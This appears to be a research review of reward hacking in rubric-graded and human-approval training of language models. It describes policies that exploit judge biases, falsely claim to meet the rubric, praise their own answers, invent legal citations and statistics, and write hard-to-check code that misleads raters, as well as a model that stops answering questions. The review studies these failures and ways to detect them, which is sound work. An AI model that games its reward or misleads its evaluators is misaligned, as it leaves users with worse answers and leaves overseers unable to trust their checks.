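The grading instructions required the judges to fail a criterion with several parts unless the answer met all of them, so a gap in the instructions did not cause the errors in the first group. The mix of errors barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges and both fields. The policy produced more answers of the kinds that the judge already overrated, and did not need to find a new kind of error to exploit.

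These groups depend on the panel being right. Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned a credit in training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied the criterion for that credit, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges awarded 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 percentage points lower without the required content than without the general remarks. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One credit requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge awards the credit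 anyway.

A policy can also gain credit by claiming to meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, a 2026 study of rubric-based training, one policy's answers increasingly stated that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for.

### How well the panel agrees with experts

The panel consists of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as a stronger reference, not the truth. To test it, they compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on 100 prompts (about 3,200 criteria) in each field. They report macro-F1 scores out of 100. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, so a judge cannot score well by passing everything.

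| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts mark answers to legal and financial questions, and each expert's macro-F1 against the other averaged 81.3. The panel therefore agrees with the experts about as closely as one expert might agree with another, although *PRBench* covers different fields.

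The strong training judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did. These figures therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it rejects a criterion that the strong judge credits. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may be panel error. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. But the unanimous verdict matched the experts no better than a single member's did, which could happen if the three models tend to make the same mistakes.

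The rise under the weak judge is better supported. That judge agreed less well with the experts, and a panel with a constant error rate would not produce a rate that climbs in one run and stays flat in another. The panel could have caused the rise only by growing harsher specifically towards answers from the policies trained with the weak judge. The expert comparison cannot rule this out, because it used different prompts and rubrics, and its answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. No expert marked the trained policies' answers, which had grown to about four times their original length in the medical run with the weak judge.

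### An outside test

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, offers a check with different questions and criteria. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Some criteria add points for what a reply should include, and others subtract points for faults. A reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

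Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on 1,000 of these conversations every 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Based on these scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

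The physicians' criteria were not used in training, but the grader is again a language model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from physicians who marked replies against shared criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so a human grader might not have been much more reliable.

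A fall of 0.015 in a single run is weak evidence by itself, but others have found larger falls. Yang and colleagues trained a different policy, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Fan and Yoon found the same divergence with a different panel.

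Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a checking judge whose errors change with the policy could produce such curves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduce this doubt in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the training judge. Yang and colleagues also found that scoring answers on a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised Claude's scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

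### A fault in the rubric

The policy trained with the strong judge scored better on HealthBench, but HealthBench is itself a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the panel of three models to compare that policy's final medical answers with the untrained model's answers to the same 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

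In the comparison without a rubric, each judge saw every pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The averages were as follows, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
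| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave the trained model a lower overall score. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. In the analysis that compared the two, overall scores in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong training judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, they fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

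The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains and put little weight on its faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what each one asks the judge to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a safety warning or a clear style, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, had 8.6%. Under a typical rubric, an answer with every listed fault could still earn about nine tenths of the reward. Faults are harder to cover than required facts because an answer can mislead or ramble in more ways than a rubric writer can list.

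In line with this split, training raised the share of presence criteria the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes went together by comparing answers to the same prompt across eight checkpoints. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading, because answers to hard prompts meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship to the number of criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers therefore contained more mistakes mainly because they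 contained more claims.

Longer answers could explain some of the fall in factual correctness even if each sentence was as reliable as before, because the judges were told to base that rating on the number of errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more. The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The "rubric-free" comparison therefore had its own standards, which penalized habits that training had encouraged. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but the 78.4% partly reflects them, and no patient or doctor took part in the comparison.

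Practising doctors' answers give some reason to doubt that rewarding a model for completeness makes it more useful. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in China answered 285 cases, each with 30 criteria written by experts. Other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average.

A rubric can also reward a falsehood directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a model-written rubric for a question that the available evidence could not answer. An answer that stated a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one.

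### Missing penalties or faulty addition

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the rubrics is correlational, since they did not retrain a policy with more penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that changed the reward and offers a different explanation. When a reward adds up separate criteria, a policy can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. For example, a correct decision to send someone to hospital may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water.

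The experiments used Qwen3-4B, with three training runs for each reward. Ordinary training raised the model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, based on separate physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

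| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion for staying on the question and suiting the asker | 34.2 |

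Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the way a reward combines criteria matters. But adding a single missing criterion recovered nearly as much, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves that criterion out of its proposed method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. The two explanations are compatible, and no reward in the table recovered the full loss.

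These experiments also show that comparisons without a rubric can depend heavily on the judge. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model. Among pairs where the judge had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 65.7% and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the corresponding figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra material as worth the length. For writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model. Which science answers are better depends on what the reader needs, so a developer who used only one of these judges could have reached the wrong conclusion.

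### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. If ℓ is the average log probability per token, the measure is

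Δ = average of [ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric)].

Δ is normally negative, because these answers are more likely when the policy is given the rubric. Suppose ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it (invented values). Then Δ is −0.3, and the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely on average. As Δ approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric as it would with it.

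This works only if the policy writes good answers when it sees the rubric, and by the panel's scores, it did. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. For the two policies trained with the weak judge, scores with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so a shrinking gap meant that the answers written without the rubric were getting closer to good ones.

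In all four runs, Δ correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Δ came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how much panel score a developer would lose by using each signal to choose a checkpoint in the medical runs with the weak judge, across the three policy sizes. The loss was at most 0.13% when choosing by Δ and between 0.45% and 1.81% when choosing by the training judge. Both losses are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off rather than collapsing.

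A developer can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show how good the answers are, and it uses the rubric as its standard. Under the strong judge, Δ kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

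## Training runs with a known fault in the reward

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows for certain which fault a policy is exploiting or when it started. Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer both from a panel's disagreements with the training judge, and the panel also makes mistakes. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a fault in the reward. They then know what the policy can exploit and can count how often it does so, which lets them test whether a detection method finds the right behaviour at the right time.

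### A bonus for a chosen bias

Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. It uses two judges, both based on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge marks each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other judge looks only for one chosen feature, and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean reward + αb,

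where α is 0.5 in the main runs. An answer with a clean reward of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature, which is more than a perfect answer earns without it.

The four planted biases favoured certain words, a warm or polite tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight resulting settings. In one HealthBench run, it learned to end its answers by inviting questions with phrases such as "feel free". In the self-praise runs, it added a note that the answer had met the user's needs.

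Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities to find when exploitation began. The first is the reward gap, the average proxy reward minus the average clean reward at each training step. The clean reward cancels out, so the gap is α times the share of answers that earned the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means one answer in five earned it. The second is the prevalence of the shortcut among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, measured with a pattern-matching program. An answer with the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to enter this group, so prevalence will tend to be higher there than among all answers.

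They smoothed both quantities over five steps and took the onset to be the first step at which both reached their thresholds. Because any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried all 12 combinations of gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most common of the 12 resulting onset steps as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

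| Training tasks | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Score on in-domain benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No exploitation | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
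| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | No exploitation | – |

These dates mark when the shortcut became common, which may not be when quality began to decline. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a bias that grows while the true reward stays flat or falls, but their rule for dating it doesn't test whether the true reward has stopped rising.

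### Why some faults go unused

Self-praise took hold several hundred steps later than tone or wording. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps of each run. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, while the ratios for the other exploited biases were between 0.86 and 1.09. A feature that often appears in good answers spreads as the policy improves, so the policy soon receives the bonus for it. When a feature is more common in poor answers, the clean reward discourages it, and it spreads only once the bonus outweighs that effect.

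The layout bias spread slowly even after it began, which explains its wide range of dates. When directly told to use the required layout, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy did not exploit two biases because it hardly ever produced the features by chance on those tasks. An experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, supports this explanation. They used mathematics problems and 14 kinds of junk answer, such as a lone opening bracket, that some judges accept as correct. They first taught a small policy to produce each kind at a low, controlled rate, then multiplied how often it produced each kind by the judge's false positive rate for that kind. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. Choosing the kind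 with the highest false positive rate would have given the correct prediction in only six. A judge can therefore have a serious fault that a policy never finds, and a cleaner training curve does not prove that the judge is sound.

Chance also affects the timing. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding problems, found that the onset depends on the training recipe, random variation, and how inclined the model was to cheat at the start. Wang and colleagues' main results rest on one run per setting, so the difference between steps 68 and 91 may be due to chance. The difference between 91 and 460 is harder to attribute to chance, especially since self-praise came late on both sets of tasks.

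### What the exploitation cost

All six exploiting policies scored lower on the benchmark for their own kind of task than a policy trained without a planted bias. Those trained on VerInstruct also scored below the untrained model's 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. On HealthBench, the policies that exploited wording and tone stayed slightly above the untrained model's 42.8 but lost most of the benefit of training. The self-praising policy fell well below the untrained model.

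On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy that praised itself scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. A developer who compared the two trained policies on Arena-Hard would therefore have kept the self-praising one, which had lost eight points on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judging model may favor some of the same features that the planted bonus rewarded. If so, Arena-Hard shared an error with the proxy even though it was not used in training. Arena-Hard scores did fall in other runs, to 7.0 for the layout bias and 8.5 for self-praise on HealthBench, so the overlap cannot be complete.

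### Finding the onset from the training log

Wang and colleagues knew roughly when each policy had started exploiting its reward, so they could test whether an AI agent would find that point from the training log alone. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, outputs and combined scores at each step, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compared early and late outputs, guessed a shortcut, counted how often it appeared, and then searched the steps where the count began to rise.

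With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Its estimate fell inside the reference range in four runs and five or six steps before it in the other two. General-purpose coding agents given the same log did worse. Claude Code running Claude Opus missed by about 46 steps on average, mostly because it dated the layout bias 180 steps too early. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs. It judged each output separately, and a polite closing line looks harmless in a single output even when nearly every answer now has one.

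The agent was better at finding when the policy's behavior changed than at identifying what had changed. In the HealthBench run with the tone bias, the version that used Qwen3.5-plus attributed the change to padding with commentary, and a version with another model attributed it to longer answers. A developer who acted on the second diagnosis might add a length penalty and leave the bonus for tone in place. Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs where exploitation had occurred, so its false alarm rate is unknown. All six shortcuts left repeated wording or structure that could be counted, but a policy that had learned to make false medical claims would leave no such pattern.

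### When two judges diverge

Without a planted fault, a developer can only compare two judges' scores. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score rise while the other falls, as happened in their medical run. If the true quality at step t is Q(t) and the judges have fixed biases c and d, their scores are Q(t) + c and Q(t) + d. These scores always differ by c − d, so they must rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from the change in direction, not from the size of the gap.

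The argument also works for judges that give a pass or a fail. Suppose a judge passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones. If a share Q of the answers is good, the judge's score is

f + (s − f)Q.

The score now rises more slowly than the true success rate, and the scores from two judges with different error rates will diverge as quality changes. A widening gap therefore does not by itself prove reward exploitation. But as long as each judge's s and f stay fixed and s is larger than f, both scores still move in the same direction as Q.

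The argument fails if a judge's errors change as the outputs change. Suppose that training raises true success from 50% to 55%, and that the checking judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Its pass rate starts at 55% and should rise to 58.5%. But the later answers are longer, and this judge is biased against long answers, so it now passes only 80% of the good ones and its pass rate falls to 53%. If the training judge's errors had not changed, its pass rate would rise. The gap between the two curves would then suggest exploitation even though the policy had improved.

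Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for when this happens. Let D be the true change in success, and let s and f be the judge's rates on the old outputs. Then

change in score = (s − f)D + δ,

where δ is the change in s times the new success rate, plus the change in f times the new failure rate. In the example, the first part is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and δ is −0.10 × 0.55 = −0.055, so the score falls by two points. The judge gets the direction wrong whenever δ has the opposite sign to D and is larger than (s − f)D in size. Small true changes are therefore the easiest to reverse.

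Li found such shifts in real judges. On 250 software problems where tests could establish whether a fix worked, all three judges in the main analysis made errors that depended on the version of the coding agent. They passed more failed fixes when the agent was more capable. On customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the official score. The study used finished agents and did not train any against the judges. Larger shifts seem likely under training, which favours whatever a judge overrates.

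Even allowing for such shifts, Yang and colleagues' science run remains strong evidence of exploitation. The checking judge's score fell by 21.5 points, so if the policy had not got worse, the judge's errors must have changed by at least that much. The answers had also visibly deteriorated. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in the run every one reached the length limit. In medicine, the score fell by only about three points, which a modest change in the judge's errors could produce.

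A developer can test for such a shift directly by having people label some outputs from an early checkpoint and some from a late one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends labelling both sides of a comparison for this reason. Wang and colleagues did a small check of this kind on their clean judge. Two of them marked outputs from 24 steps across several runs, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That single average covers all the steps, so it cannot show whether the judge's errors grew after the onset. The two markers also used the judge's own rubrics, so they would have missed any fault in the rubrics themselves.

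### A true reward computed exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward, so the check cannot drift. The policy must explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

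One of the faulty rewards checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. The policy learned to cite unnecessary features, and in one late example it cited eight when only three mattered. On new requests, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667, a divergence that a change in a judge's taste cannot explain. Policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average.

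Ten further runs with different software, models and settings all ended with a lower true reward than their comparison runs, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, smaller than the 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not find out why.

The same experiment also produced a large gap between proxy and true reward without any exploitation. A second reward scored only whether the policy stated the correct decision, which it already did almost every time. The policy's proxy reward was 1.000 and its true reward was 0.714, a gap that would normally make exploitation a likely explanation. But the training method relies on differences in reward among several answers to the same prompt, and here the answers nearly always received the same reward. In 137 of the 150 steps there was nothing to learn from, so the policy did not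 improve.

A third reward used a copy of the access rules with one rule missing. It scored the policy's explanations 0.31 too low in one run and 0.38 too low in another, but the policy's true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact reward. The faulty copy usually scored better explanations higher than worse ones, which was enough for training. Yang and colleagues were therefore right to ignore the size of the gap.

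### A legal model that stopped answering

An exact answer key can still mislead if it scores missing answers badly. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer. It was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length,

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at three.

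On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Accuracy here is the share of questions the model answered in the required form, multiplied by the share of those answers that were correct:

- before training: 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500
- after training: 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072

The model gave 160 correct answers out of 288 before training and 23 out of 35 after. The number of correct answers fell only because the model answered fewer questions. When the trained model answered, it was right slightly more often than before, but 35 answers are too few to show an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered only five and got one right.

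Before training, the model answered one question about a consumer contract with just "Answer: Yes", which was correct. Afterwards it wrote 203 words on the same question, explaining that an invalid clause does not invalidate the rest of an agreement, but never answered yes or no.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward that they did not use in training. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The original model gave 160 correct and 128 wrong answers, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model gave 23 correct and 12 wrong answers, for an average of 0.03. The average fell by only 0.07 even though correct answers fell from 160 to 23, because a model that is right about half the time scores little more than one that never answers. During training the true reward stayed flat near zero, so anyone who watched it alone could have concluded that little had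 changed.

### Two measures of divergence

Sahoo and Shenk tried to detect the exploitation by calculating a rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the most recent 128 outputs. A value near 1 means that outputs with higher proxy rewards also tend to be correct. The correlation stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02. This is good evidence that the proxy did not measure correctness, but it does not show when the exploitation began, because a hand-built reward that ignores the answer might show no correlation from the first step. Late in the run, most outputs also had a true reward of exactly 0, which left little variation to correlate with the proxy reward.

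Their other measure, the regret gap, compares how far the two rewards have moved since the start. If P is the smoothed proxy reward and T the smoothed true reward, it is

[P(t) − P(0)] − a[T(t) − T(0)].

The constant a converts true reward into proxy reward. It is the slope of a line fitted to the two rewards over the first tenth of training, when Sahoo and Shenk assume the rewards move together. If they keep moving together, the regret gap stays at zero. The gap ended at 1.10, so the policy had gained about 1.1 points of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward.

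Their own results cast doubt on that assumption. On the smaller question set, accuracy fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, within the first tenth of the 476 steps, while the proxy reward rose. A slope fitted to a period like that can be negative, and a fall in true reward then makes the regret gap look smaller. For example, if the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 and the true reward has fallen by 0.2, the gap is 1.9 with a slope of 2 but only 1.1 with a slope of −2. Developers who use this measure should fit the slope on checkpoints where they have confirmed that quality was improving.

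### Two explanations for the missing answers

The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk prove that a policy that never answers can earn at least as much proxy reward as one that answers in equally long and ornate text, because the reward does not penalize leaving the answer out.

The other possibility is that the model ran out of tokens before it reached the required answer, which came last. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. If a model uses all the available tokens, its final line will be cut off, whether or not it was going to answer.

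The second explanation seems more likely. The proof shows that leaving out the answer does not lower the reward, but neither does adding one to a long text, unless space is short. Sahoo and Shenk point out that running the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question, but they did not do so. Both explanations involve exploitation of the length reward, but they call for different repairs. If the limit is the cause, asking for the answer first and capping the length reward might be enough. If the model has learned to avoid answering, the reward needs a large enough bonus for correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1, while late outputs averaged about 1.0, so the bonus would have to be more than two points for a bare correct answer to score higher.

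Other experiments have produced deliberate non-answers by setting rewards that favor them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a model that was right on about 70% of problems before training. Under a penalty that set this threshold at about 90%, it learned to say "I don't know" at least 99% of the time, even on problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts, where answering would still have had the higher expected reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model went from almost never declining medical exam questions to declining all of them as the reward for declining rose from −0.5 to 0.3.

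Such a model would get a perfect score on a check that counts only wrong answers, and the legal model would have shown a slight improvement on a check that measures only accuracy among the answers given. Evaluators should also measure the share of questions answered and compare it with the share before training.

### Citations that only look right

The legal model's citations rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per output, and Sahoo and Shenk tested whether they were plausible. Their program checked that volume, page and year numbers fell within reasonable bounds. For a case name on its own, it required only that each party's name have at least three letters, so an invented name could pass. After training, the program found 12 case names in the outputs for the 84 questions, and all 12 passed.

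Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long", which Sahoo and Shenk suspect the model had memorised as a pattern. Another was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case. "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, also a real case, shortened because the program kept only one word for each party. The format check gave all of these the same result. Only searching a case database for the full name from the output can distinguish a real case from a garbled or invented one.

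Sahoo and Shenk did not run that search, so the share of invented cases is unknown. They recommend rewarding only citations that a database can match. That would remove the reward for inventing cases, but a policy could still earn reward by citing real cases that are irrelevant to the question. To catch that, someone has to read the case and decide whether it supports the argument.

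## Human approval as the reward and as the check

Someone who reads a legal case to decide whether it supports an argument can misjudge it, and a policy trained to win approval may learn to make such mistakes more likely. The Reddit summariser did not learn to do this, since anyone could see that "pls halp" was a fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a more troubling case, in which a policy's mistakes become harder to spot as its approval rises. They chose tasks for which they had the correct answers but their raters did not.

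### Raters in a hurry

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

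Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and choose the better one. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so for programming they simulated a hurried rater. Raters in their pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts. True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

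For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had dismissed applicants who were careless or agreed blindly during practice. The raters saw answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody judged the same question twice.

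| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the two sets of wrong answers were.

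In programming, the raters' approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount, as would happen if nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading run, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the raters approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. They were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

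Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% in the first reading run, 76% in the second and 90% in programming.

### What the models learned to do

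The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, some of the invented evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, and one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was plausible. One rater approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

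The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. It also avoided the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. When raters couldn't follow a program, they relied on their own tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout let a rater see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests that the rater wrote, and the rater wrongly accepted it. Those three tests weren't used in training, but they probably resembled the two easy ones that were.

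As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and repeated the human study on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Training didn't reward the reading model for better arguments, and its arguments often left raters unsure. When raters judged programs, they became more confident and better calibrated. The misleading answers therefore seem to have come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

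### Missing text in the reading experiment

The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each story to about 482 tokens, a tenth of the average length, before the policy received it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

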